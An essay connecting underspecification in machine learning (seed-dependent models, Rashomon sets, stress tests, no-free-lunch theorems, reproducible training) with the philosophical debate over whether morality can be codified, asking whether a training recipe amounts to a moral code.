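# Underspecification in Machine Learning and the Codification of Morality

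## Codifying morality and learning from examples

Underspecification in machine learning occurs when the same training method can produce many models that do equally well on test data but disagree about cases unlike that data. Moral philosophers have an older, similar dispute about whether a finite set of principles could capture what a morally competent person knows, or whether acting well always takes some judgment that the principles leave out. Researchers connected the two subjects when they began to train neural networks on large collections of human moral judgments. The question is now a practical one too, because companies have to decide how their language models should answer moral questions that nobody foresaw.

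### The uncodifiability thesis

Codification, in the strict sense, is a finite statement of principles that settles moral verdicts without further moral judgment. This is a high standard, but philosophers did aim for it. Utilitarians (who judge acts by the welfare they produce) and deontologists (who judge them by duties) commonly wanted a moral code that would identify the right action in any particular case, worded so that a person with no virtue could apply it correctly, according to part of an encyclopedia entry on virtue ethics reproduced in Peped's *Is it impossible to apply the virtues?*.

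John McDowell (1979) gave the classic statement of the opposing view in *Virtue and Reason*. His uncodifiability thesis is that no such code captures what a morally competent person knows. McDowell argues that however subtle the drafter of the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes the drafter as wrong. This can happen even if the drafter has not changed their mind, because their moral view was never "susceptible of capture in any universal formula". McDowell takes the idea from Aristotle, who thought that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part.

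The rule that you should return what you borrow gives the right answer when a friend lends you a book and asks for it back. But suppose you find out that the friend stole the book from the library. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, lists this among the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's favourite examples. Dancy holds that having borrowed the book now gives you no reason at all to return it to the friend.

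We can amend the rule to say that you should return what you borrow to its rightful owner, which handles the case of the stolen book. But the amended rule still fails if the owner begged you last week to keep her novel from her until her exams were over, whatever she might say in the meantime. We could amend the rule again, and the disagreement is over whether the amendments ever end. The handout argues, against Dancy, that they probably do, since it is difficult to think of more than three or four such qualifications for any one of these cases.

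That seems fair for a rule about books. But McDowell's claim is about a whole moral outlook, where different concerns can conflict in one situation. A kind person attends to other people's feelings, but sometimes what matters is that somebody else has a right, and sparing feelings would be wrong. Being kind therefore includes knowing when fairness should take priority. McDowell sees no limit to the ways such concerns can combine, and he thinks nobody can rank them in advance for every situation.

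McDowell's thesis leaves open whether every moral question has exactly one right answer. He accepts that rough generalizations help in teaching and that the right way to see a situation is not always obvious at first sight. Many readers will still resist the thesis. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) describes a reason: moral action is rational, rational action is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone stays consistent except by following a rule. McDowell regards this as a prejudice, drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of what following a rule involves.

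### Particularism, generalism and the two jobs of principles

Generalists hold that morality depends on moral principles, and particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) treats both as families of views. McDowell has inspired many particularists but tends not to call himself one.

Particularism and uncodifiability are different claims, though they are easily confused. Richard Holton has defended a position on which every moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. This rules out a code but not principles. Dancy's later particularism holds only that moral thought does not depend on a supply of suitable principles. As Väyrynen (2011) points out in *Moral Particularism*, a particularist of this kind can admit that morality happens to show patterns which principles capture,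 and so could accept a successful moral code and remain a particularist.

The best-known argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one setting may be irrelevant, or count against it, in another. The stolen book is one example, and a promise made under duress is another. Generalists answer that holism alone does not establish particularism, because the conditions under which a fact changes its force might follow a finite pattern. In 1930, W. D. Ross took a position in between. He thought one could list the kinds of consideration that always carry some weight, such as promises and gratitude, but that no useful exceptionless principle determines what to do, all things considered, when they conflict.

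The purpose of a principle also matters. Some principles are standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, while others are guides, which help people act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" states what success consists in but gives an investor almost no help in deciding what to do, while "have a diversified portfolio" is advice an investor can follow. Many utilitarians treat their principle only as a standard. Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative (act only on a maxim you could will as a universal law) to be both a standard and a guide.

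A guide can be good and still require judgment. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a park with the rule "No vehicles". Somebody has to decide whether a war memorial that includes a Jeep breaks the rule, because the rule does not settle the question. Such a guide is not a codification in the strict sense, so a person can accept the uncodifiability thesis and still use rules every day.

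Standards must also explain why verdicts are correct, a requirement that bears on machines. Suppose a table paired every complete description of a possible act with the correct verdict. Generalists and particularists mostly agree that the table would not be a principle or a set of principles. It would be full of irrelevant detail (whether the act took place east of Hollywood, in Väyrynen's example) and would not explain what makes the verdicts right.

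### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning fits a machine learning system to examples that people have already labeled. Each example pairs an input *x*, such as a sentence describing an act, with a label *y*, such as "wrong". A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights and written together as *w*. Given an input, the network computes an output *f*(*x*; *w*). The learned function is the trained network's full mapping from inputs to outputs.

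Training needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 and "wrong" is the label, the loss on that example is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The average over all *n* examples is

L(*w*) = (1/*n*) · Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*; *w*), *yᵢ*).

An optimizer, a procedure for changing the weights, then moves them a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule that connects descriptions to verdicts. The programmers choose the data, the architecture (the form of the formula), the loss, and the optimizer and its settings. They also choose a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Together, these choices make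 up the training recipe. Two runs that differ only in the seed generally end with different weights.

A network could reach a low loss by memorizing the answers, so developers keep some examples out of training and test on those. Accuracy on this held-out set is the usual evidence that the network has learned something general. But the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the test does not measure how the network handles cases unlike anything in that source. Engineers call such cases off-distribution.

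Fit to the data alone does not determine what a learner will predict about new cases. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, describe a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the data from some set of candidate rules. If nothing limits the set, the data permit every possible inference about new cases. For example, ten new yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers, and an unlimited set contains a rule for each pattern that also fits all the old data perfectly. Learning therefore requires inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit equally well. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture and the optimizer, among other things, and often nobody chose it on purpose.

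With suitable limits on the rules and enough data, the mathematics guarantees that the chosen rule will very probably do almost as well as the best rule in the set. In the simple case that Harman and Kulkarni describe, this guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. That assumption is doubtful for unprecedented moral cases.

### Training a language model

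Today's language models go through several stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, describes a sequence that begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next piece of text across an immense body of writing and the text supplies the labels. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more selected body of text, and a further stage extends the length of text the model can handle. Supervised fine-tuning then uses example conversations that show how an assistant should respond. In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes those more likely.

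*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a final training phase that uses rewards a program can verify, which works well for arithmetic. No one has a program that verifies whether breaking a promise was right, so moral training relies instead on demonstrations, comparisons, and graders who apply written guidance. By the time a developer supplies the first moral demonstration, the network has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about conduct, from novels to court judgments, and that writing is as much a part of its training as the demonstrations are.

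Developers who write guidance for their models face a new form of the philosophers' dispute. Several publish a model spec, also called a constitution, which describes how their model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, weighs clear rules against cultivated judgment. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they fail in situations that their writers did not anticipate. One example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", which is a sensible default but bad for the occasional person whose interests it does not serve. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise favours judgment. Fortune (2026) described the document as a move away from a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response,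 towards explaining why the company wants certain behaviour.

Whether that approach is better is partly an empirical question. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) observe that developers' choices between rules and explanations "have largely been settled through philosophical argument". They also suspect that demonstrations underspecify how the model should generalize, especially when it is meant to learn complex principles.

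### Verdicts without written rules

Trained networks seemed to offer a way around the dispute because they give moral verdicts without anyone having to codify morality. The best-known early attempt was Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) and trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. Delphi correctly judged 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. It also handled small changes to a situation that simple rules get wrong. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

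This resembles moral education as McDowell describes it. A pupil sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and goes on to new instances without ever receiving a universal principle. McDowell adds, however, that this takes place against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. A network lacks that background, or has it only second-hand through human text, and how much that matters is an open question.

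A generalist can interpret the same success differently, as a sign that the network may have learned principles nobody had yet stated. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) gives this some support. It compares a neural network with a simpler model built on explicit principles and finds that the network predicts people's moral judgments more accurately. It then derives six new principles from the problems where the network did better and adds them to the simpler model, raising that model's accuracy to 77.1% and nearly closing the gap. So people can sometimes state part of what a network has learned. But the study covered a bounded family of problems, and matching the network's accuracy across a test set does not show that the simpler model would give the same judgment as the network on a case outside that family.

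Delphi's 92.8% accuracy measures how often it agrees with crowdsourced labels. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports critics' objection that an average of people's moral judgments tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, which does not make it correct. An answer that matches the labels may therefore still be wrong. The difficulty with novel cases would remain even if every label were beyond dispute.

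The borrowed book example shows why. Suppose a training set contains a thousand cases about returning borrowed things, and in every case the lender is also the owner. The function *f* gives the verdict "return it to the lender", and *g* gives "return it to the rightful owner". Both fit all thousand examples, and both are correct on held-out cases from the same source, because every lender there is also an owner. They disagree about the stolen book, which *f* would return to the friend and *g* to the library. Nothing in the examples favours *g* over *f*, but a network trained on them will still give some verdict on the stolen book.

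Something about the training recipe determines which verdict the model reaches. It might be a bias toward simpler functions that comes with the architecture, the many stories about thieves in the pretraining text, a sentence about ownership in the developer's model spec, or only the random seed. The question is whether that factor is a code or a form of judgment. If it is a code, someone could in principle state it in finite terms and derive the verdict from that statement without using moral judgment. If it is judgment, it has to involve something like the sensitivity McDowell had in mind, which picks out the theft as the fact that matters here. It may also be neither, as when a different seed would have produced the verdict that the book should go back to the friend.

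## Why many networks fit the same training data

Changing the random seed can change the verdict on the stolen book only if at least two functions fit the training data equally well and training can reach either one. Both conditions can hold even in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A model with two weights

Suppose every case has two features, "breaks a promise" and "causes harm", each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the training data the two always occur together. Every case is therefore either (1,1), which carries the label 1 for "wrong", or (0,0), which carries the label 0. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

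*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

For the input (0,0), the output is 0 whatever the weights are. For (1,1), the output is *w*₁ + *w*₂. The model fits the data perfectly whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that equation.

Training picks one of them. If half the cases are of each kind, the average squared error is

L = ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)².

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of L with respect to that weight. Here the slope is *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1 for both weights, so every step moves both by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, a model that starts at (0, 0) moves to (0.1, 0.1), then to (0.18, 0.18), and settles at (0.5, 0.5). Training moves the sum of the weights toward 1 without changing the difference between them.

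| Starting weights | Final weights | Score: broken promise with harm | Score: broken promise, no harm | Score: harm, no broken promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly and would be just as accurate on any held-out case from the same source. But they score a harmless broken promise at 0.5, 1 and 0. In general the score for such a case is (1 + *d*)/2, where *d* is the starting value of *w*₁ − *w*₂, which is usually random. More data of the same kind would not help, because further cases of (1,1) only repeat the equation *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, but one labelled example of a harmless broken promise would determine both weights.

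This is an instance of a general result. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, study linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights bring the loss to zero. With squared error and similar losses, if gradient descent reaches one of these settings, it reaches the one closest to its starting point, because each update to the weights is a combination of the training inputs. In the promise example, the weights can therefore move only along the direction (1,1). Step size doesn't affect which solution gradient descent reaches, though it does for some other optimizers.

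The way a programmer writes down the weights can also change how a network judges broken promises, and the programmer could make that choice without thinking about promises at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, covers the case in which each weight is the square of an underlying number that training adjusts. In the promise example, gradient descent then multiplies both underlying numbers by the same factor at each step, which preserves the ratio of the weights instead of their difference. From starting weights of 0.04 and 0.01, the ordinary version ends at (0.515, 0.485) and the squared version at (0.8, 0.2). Both fit the data perfectly, but a harmless broken promise scores about 0.52 in the ordinary version and 0.8 in the squared version.

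Neural networks have vastly more weights than this, often far more than they need to fit their examples. Some of the resulting freedom is harmless, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Other changes to the weights produce a different function that still fits the examples. Good solutions are not always isolated from one another. Researchers used to picture separately trained networks in separate valleys of low loss, but *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes later work that connected such networks by paths along which the loss hardly changes. In the promise example, the path is the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

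### Underspecification and structural failure

The standard account of this condition comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They start from what they call a pipeline, which the paper's journal version (2022) defines as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. It is roughly the training recipe together with the held-out test. Let *P* be the source of the training cases, let F be the set of functions the recipe could return, and let the risk R(*f*) be the average loss of a function *f* on cases drawn from *P*. F* is the set of functions whose risk is close to the best available. With a small tolerance ε,

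F* = { *f* in F : R(*f*) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest risk of any function in F. The pipeline returns one member of F*. It is underspecified when F* has many distinct members. This does no damage if they all behave alike wherever people use them, but they may agree on cases from *P* and differ elsewhere. In the promise example, with ε at zero, F* is the whole line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their pipeline enforces. A developer might want a model that treats breaking a promise as wrong in itself, and F* contains such a function. But the pipeline enforces only accuracy on cases from *P*, so it doesn't guarantee that the developer will get that function.

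A model can also fail for what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural reason. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with ink before photographing them, so the ink predicts cancer in a collection of such photographs. A network that relies on the ink will then do better on held-out photographs than one that ignores it. The pipeline works as designed, but the data are flawed. A moral data set could have the same defect if hurried crowd workers tended to label any description containing a swear word as "wrong". A network could then raise its held-out accuracy by relying on swear words.

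When a failure is structural, good behaviour lowers held-out accuracy, as ignoring the ink does. In the promise example, which is underspecified, a developer could choose (1, 0) over (0, 1) without losing any accuracy. Structural failures therefore call for different data or different labels, while an underspecified pipeline needs more information to choose within F*. That information could come from more varied data, a constraint on the function, or a better starting point. Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two problems apart, because a structural defect tends to produce the same mistake every time. Real pipelines can have both problems at once.

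### One hundred copies of BERT

The promise example is contrived, since its two features always occur together in training. Ordinary data sets are messier, but an experiment with BERT, a language model from Google, is strong evidence against relying on them to contain enough odd cases to single out one function. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on a large collection of sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

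All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out pairs, so by the usual evidence they were effectively the same model. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and all 100 labeled 6,526 pairs correctly.

They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This gives the right answer for "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", which implies that the secretaries saw the actors, but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%. The range was even wider, from 4% to 76%, for a type of sentence with a phrase such as "behind the manager" in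 the middle.

Some mistakes hardly varied between copies. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. The wrong answer came from the parts of the training recipe that all the copies shared, so agreement across many training runs is poor evidence that the runs are right.

McCoy and colleagues think the loss probably has many low points that the optimizer is about equally likely to reach, so small accidents determine which one it finds. They suggest reducing the variation by using models with stronger inductive biases or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. They also point out that children arrive at much the same grammar even though they hear very different sentences. McDowell expected similar convergence among moral pupils who share a human nature, although convergence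 on new moral cases is far less obvious than convergence on grammar.

McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, that is closer to the promise example. The researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types on an artificial training set that fitted two generalizations equally well. Some types favoured the same generalization in every run. Others strongly favoured one generalization in some runs and its rival in other runs. Architecture therefore sometimes determines which generalization a network learns when the data do not.

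### Stress tests

A developer cannot see this kind of variation from held-out accuracy alone. D'Amour and colleagues propose three kinds of stress tests to check requirements that held-out accuracy does not. Stratified tests compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Shifted tests use cases from a new source, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Contrastive tests change one thing in an input, such as "he" to "she", and check whether the output changes only when it should.

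To find out whether a pipeline is underspecified, researchers train a set of models, changing only something that has no practical effect on held-out accuracy, mainly the random seed. They then compare how much the models' results vary on the stress test and on the ordinary test. If the results vary much more on the stress test, the pipeline does not determine the behaviour that the stress test measures.

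In one case study, D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image classifiers of a standard design, ResNet-50, on the same photographs and changed only the seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, a widely used image collection. The stress test used the same test photographs with a common kind of damage added, such as pixelation or motion blur. D'Amour and Heller report that for some kinds of damage, accuracy varied between classifiers by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. A classifier that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another, so a single stress test could not have identified the best model.

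Larger models that had first learned from 300 million images showed a similar pattern, even though the researchers changed the seed only at the fine-tuning stage. In these image models, pretraining did not settle everything that the fine-tuning examples left open. This matters for moral training, which often also consists of a vast pretraining stage followed by a much smaller set of moral examples.

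Another study tested models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The images came from several types of camera, and the researchers excluded the fifth type from training. They again trained models that differed only in their seeds. On images from the excluded camera, the models' performance varied more than their ordinary test results suggested. How well a model worked in a hospital that bought that camera would therefore have depended partly on its seed. Models for diagnosing skin conditions behaved similarly. Their overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy for particular skin types varied more.

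Some of the other cases concern what a model bases its predictions on, as well as how accurate they are. Using 100 predictors built on BERT, the team found that the seed affected how much a model relied on associations between gender and occupation. In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, the seed affected how much the prediction depended on the patient's physiology and how much on the hospital's routines. A doctor would care about that difference even if the predictions were equally accurate.

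The results show that held-out accuracy is not enough to evaluate networks from these pipelines. Only the seed changed between training runs, so there is little doubt about the cause of the divergence. The results are weaker evidence of how common serious divergence is, because the researchers chose stress tests where they had some reason to expect trouble. The networks are also old, so how much current language models diverge on new moral cases would need to be tested separately.

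Stress tests are harder to write for morality than for images because the right answer is not always agreed. A blurred photograph of a bird still shows a bird, so everyone knows what the classifier should answer. Some moral tests are as clear, since nearly everyone agrees that changing a thief's name should not change the verdict on the theft. But before anyone can write a test for the harmless broken promise, somebody has to decide whether it is wrong. D'Amour and Heller advise developers to make their requirements measurable and to expect to keep revising them as the requirements and the world change. Each added test would rule out some members of F*, but it would not follow that a finite list of tests could rule out all the bad ones. McDowell denies a similar claim about rules.

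### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew well before deep learning that equally good models can conflict. In 2001 Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting testimony. Breiman worried about what it meant for explanation. If several models predict equally well but each implies a different account of how the data arose, an analyst should not trust an account just because one of the models implies it.

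Later work made the idea precise. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a definition from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in which the Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen class whose error on the data is within ε of the best model's. This set is nearly the same as F*, except that F* uses the average error over everything the source might produce instead of the error on an actual data set.

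Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure how much the models in such a set disagree about individual people. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single competing model replaced the best one. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the best one. In a data set on criminal reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the resulting problem with a phrase from Black, Raghavan and Barocas, a "crisis of justifiability". An applicant whom one model turns down for a loan has a fair complaint if an equally accurate model would have approved it. Someone whom a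 machine judges to have acted wrongly could make the same complaint.

Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on the disagreement. If the best model has error rate R, a model with an error rate of at most R + ε can disagree with it on at most 2R + ε of cases. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Delphi disagreed with its crowdsourced labels on 7.2% of held-out cases, so an equally accurate rival could differ from it on at most 14.4% of them. The copies of BERT had error rates of about 16%, which allowed disagreement on up to about 32% of the ordinary test, but an average pair disagreed on only 6.9%.

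But this limit applies only to the data set used to measure the error. In the promise example R is zero, so equally good models must give the same answers on the training cases, yet their answers on the harmless broken promise cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Better accuracy on a collection of moral judgments reduces how much models can disagree within that collection, but it does not guarantee less disagreement on new kinds of cases.

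Models can also give the same verdict based on different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and treats it as a separate dimension from the number of near-optimal models and the conflicts between their predictions. To study it, Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets, changing only the seed. The networks performed about equally well, but standard methods for explaining their decisions often picked out different features for the same applicant. In the promise example, all three models give a score of 1 to a broken promise that does harm, but with weights (1, 0) the whole score comes from the promise, and with (0, 1) it comes from the harm. Anyone who wants moral principles to explain why an act is wrong would count this as a disagreement.

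Nobody can list the full Rashomon set of a neural network, so researchers approximate it by retraining. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends varying the training data and the settings as well as the seed, since each produces conflicts that the others miss. Marx and colleagues warn that any sample of models may understate the disagreement, because it will not include every competing model. The range that McCoy and colleagues found, from 0% to 66.2%, is therefore a lower bound on the range their data allowed. They suspect that repeating BERT's pretraining with new seeds would have widened it.

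### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes draw a much stronger conclusion, that data never give any reason to prefer one answer about a new case to another. They may cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and has to predict whether the other two are. Both could be tasty, neither could be, or only one or only the other could be. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one of these four cases, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in the remaining case. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner can expect to be right half the time.

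The promise example has the same structure. The data cover two of the four possible cases. The other two, a broken promise that causes no harm and harm without a broken promise, can again be labeled in four ways. The model with weights (1, 0), the model with weights (0, 1) and a coin flip all have the same average accuracy on these two cases across the four labelings.

The theorem's conclusion depends on treating all possibilities as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that this amounts to assuming that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones. A moral outlook on which breaking promises is wrong except on odd-numbered dates would be as likely as one on which the date is irrelevant. Learning is impossible by definition under this assumption, but nobody has to accept it, so the theorem does not show that all learning methods are equally good in the real world. In *The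 No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data sets are far more orderly than the assumption implies, and that neural networks tend to favour simple functions, which suits such data.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats the uniform average over all possible problems as a tool for exposing assumptions, and denies having recommended it. His favourite illustration compares cross-validation, which picks whichever method did best on held-out data, with a perverse procedure that picks whichever did worst. Across all possible problems, equally weighted, the perverse procedure wins as often as the sensible one, yet hardly any scientist would use it. Wolpert concludes that our trust in held-out testing rests on an assumption about which problems occur in the world, which nobody has managed to state formally. Sterkenburg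 and Grünwald reply that Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof, since he has given no reason to think that a probability distribution over possible worlds exists, let alone a uniform one.

The two sides agree on a weaker result. For any method that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This states more exactly the point that learning requires an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the result is less alarming than it sounds, because many standard methods also take an explicit set of candidate functions as input. Guarantees like the one Harman and Kulkarni describe can then justify these methods relative to that set. For moral learning, someone still has to supply a set that contains a good moral function, and the guarantees do not help with that.

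This result also differs from underspecification. The theorem applies even to a recipe with a fixed seed, which returns the same function every time. Nor does the theorem imply that 100 copies of BERT should diverge on swapped subjects and objects. Their divergence was a discovery about one recipe, and a recipe with a stronger bias might have produced 100 copies that agreed.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that the theorems cover only formal procedures that fully determine which conclusion follows from which data. This excludes reasoning with irreducibly informal elements, which may include everyday human reasoning. If McDowell is right that no code captures what a morally competent person knows, the theorems may not apply to that person's judgment. They do apply to a trained network's verdicts, because the network's training recipe, including the seed, is a formal procedure.

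## The view that the training recipe is a moral code

If a training recipe is a formal procedure, someone could write it down in full, including the data and the seed. The text would be very long but finite. Anyone who followed it exactly would get the same weights, and those weights give an output for every input the network accepts. On this view, a developer who trains a network on moral judgments has written a moral code, though in a form that nobody would think of reading.

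### The case for the view

The recipe fits the strict definition of codification well, because running a training program takes no moral judgment. The people who chose and labelled the examples used judgment, but like legislators, they finished before anyone applied the rules. Once the recipe is complete, a clerk with no moral sense could work out the network's verdict on the stolen book, given unlimited paper and time. Philosophers once hoped to write a moral code that a person with no virtue, like this clerk, could apply.

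On this view, people once codified morality by arguing over the wording of rules, and developers now do it by choosing which cases go into the data, how to build the network and which optimizer to use. Each of these choices can change a verdict. In the two-feature model of promises and harm, even the way the programmer wrote down the weights affected the verdicts. If the developer also trains the network on a written model spec, the spec is one more part of the moral code.

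Nobody can state the rules such a network follows, but this is no special defect in a recipe if rules that people cannot state also govern much of their own behaviour. Seo and Thorson (2022) give reason to think so in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*. They treat a rule as a procedure that relates a description of a situation to a state of affairs, and they argue that one can write moral rules as programs. For example, the rule against leaving a shop with goods you haven't paid for relates being in a shop to having paid. You need further rules to apply it, such as those for recognizing a shop, and you are unaware of most of them.

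Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, argues that a system made of mechanical parts need not behave by following rules. A neuron follows a very simple rule, firing fully or not at all, yet the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons produce thinking that does not follow rules in that sense. Stenseke thinks the same can be true of a large artificial network, and mentions Guarini's networks, which learned to sort cases into permissible and impermissible without explicit principles. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine has to consult a rulebook, but it does not refute the recipe view, which requires only that the verdicts follow from a finite text.

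### Whether the text yields one function

The clerk would get the same weights every time, but real computers often don't. They round nearly every number they compute, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Developers train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

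Training can magnify these tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences of random numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that jointly determine a trained model's behaviour, including the code, the data, compiler versions, the GPU's driver and the layout of the connections between machines.

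Even with the same weights and the same seed, a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. As *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains, this can happen because a server handles requests from several users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Somebody who asked about the stolen book at a busy hour could in principle get a different verdict from somebody who asked at night, though probably only if the network's scores for the two verdicts were nearly equal. Engineers can prevent this variation. In the tests that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes, the same model and inputs gave outputs identical to the last bit once the researchers fixed the hardware, the software, the number format and the division of work between chips.

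Training is harder to control, but Donaghy and colleagues controlled it for Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They distinguish determinism, in which one machine repeats its own results, from reproducibility, in which different machines produce identical results. To get reproducibility, they fixed the order of addition in every sum and computed each random number directly from the seed and a position in a sequence. Anyone can replay any training step on fairly ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published record. A single hash, a short code that depends on every detail of the run, identifies the run. This cost about five times as much as training with standard optimized software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic training code that slows training very little.

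So nondeterminism does not refute the recipe view, but it makes the recipe longer. The recipe for Open-1B has to include an instruction to treat certain numbers very close to zero as zero, which Donaghy and colleagues adopted because Apple's GPUs do so. If such a recipe is a moral code, this instruction is part of the code and could in principle affect whether the book goes back to the library.

### What people want from a code

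The argument for the recipe view seems to apply to people too. Seo and Thorson assume that human moral reasoning is a kind of computation. If they are right, a complete description of a wise person's brain and surroundings, together with the laws of physics, would be a finite text from which that person's verdicts follow. McDowell's thesis would then be false for a reason that has nothing to do with morality. Neither side in the old dispute thought that a good enough brain scan would settle it, so the strict definition must leave out something that people wanted from a code.

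Those who sought a moral code certainly wanted it to be finite. Richard Holton explains why in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). Particularists can accept that a list of every possible act with its correct verdict exists in principle. That list would be infinite, and they deny that any finite set of finite principles could give the same verdicts. Holton adds that their worries would remain if the number of acts were finite but too large to survey. This matters for language models, which accept inputs only up to a certain length and so have a finite number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten pieces. A list of verdicts on all of them would be finite but useless, so a code should also be far shorter than the list it replaces.

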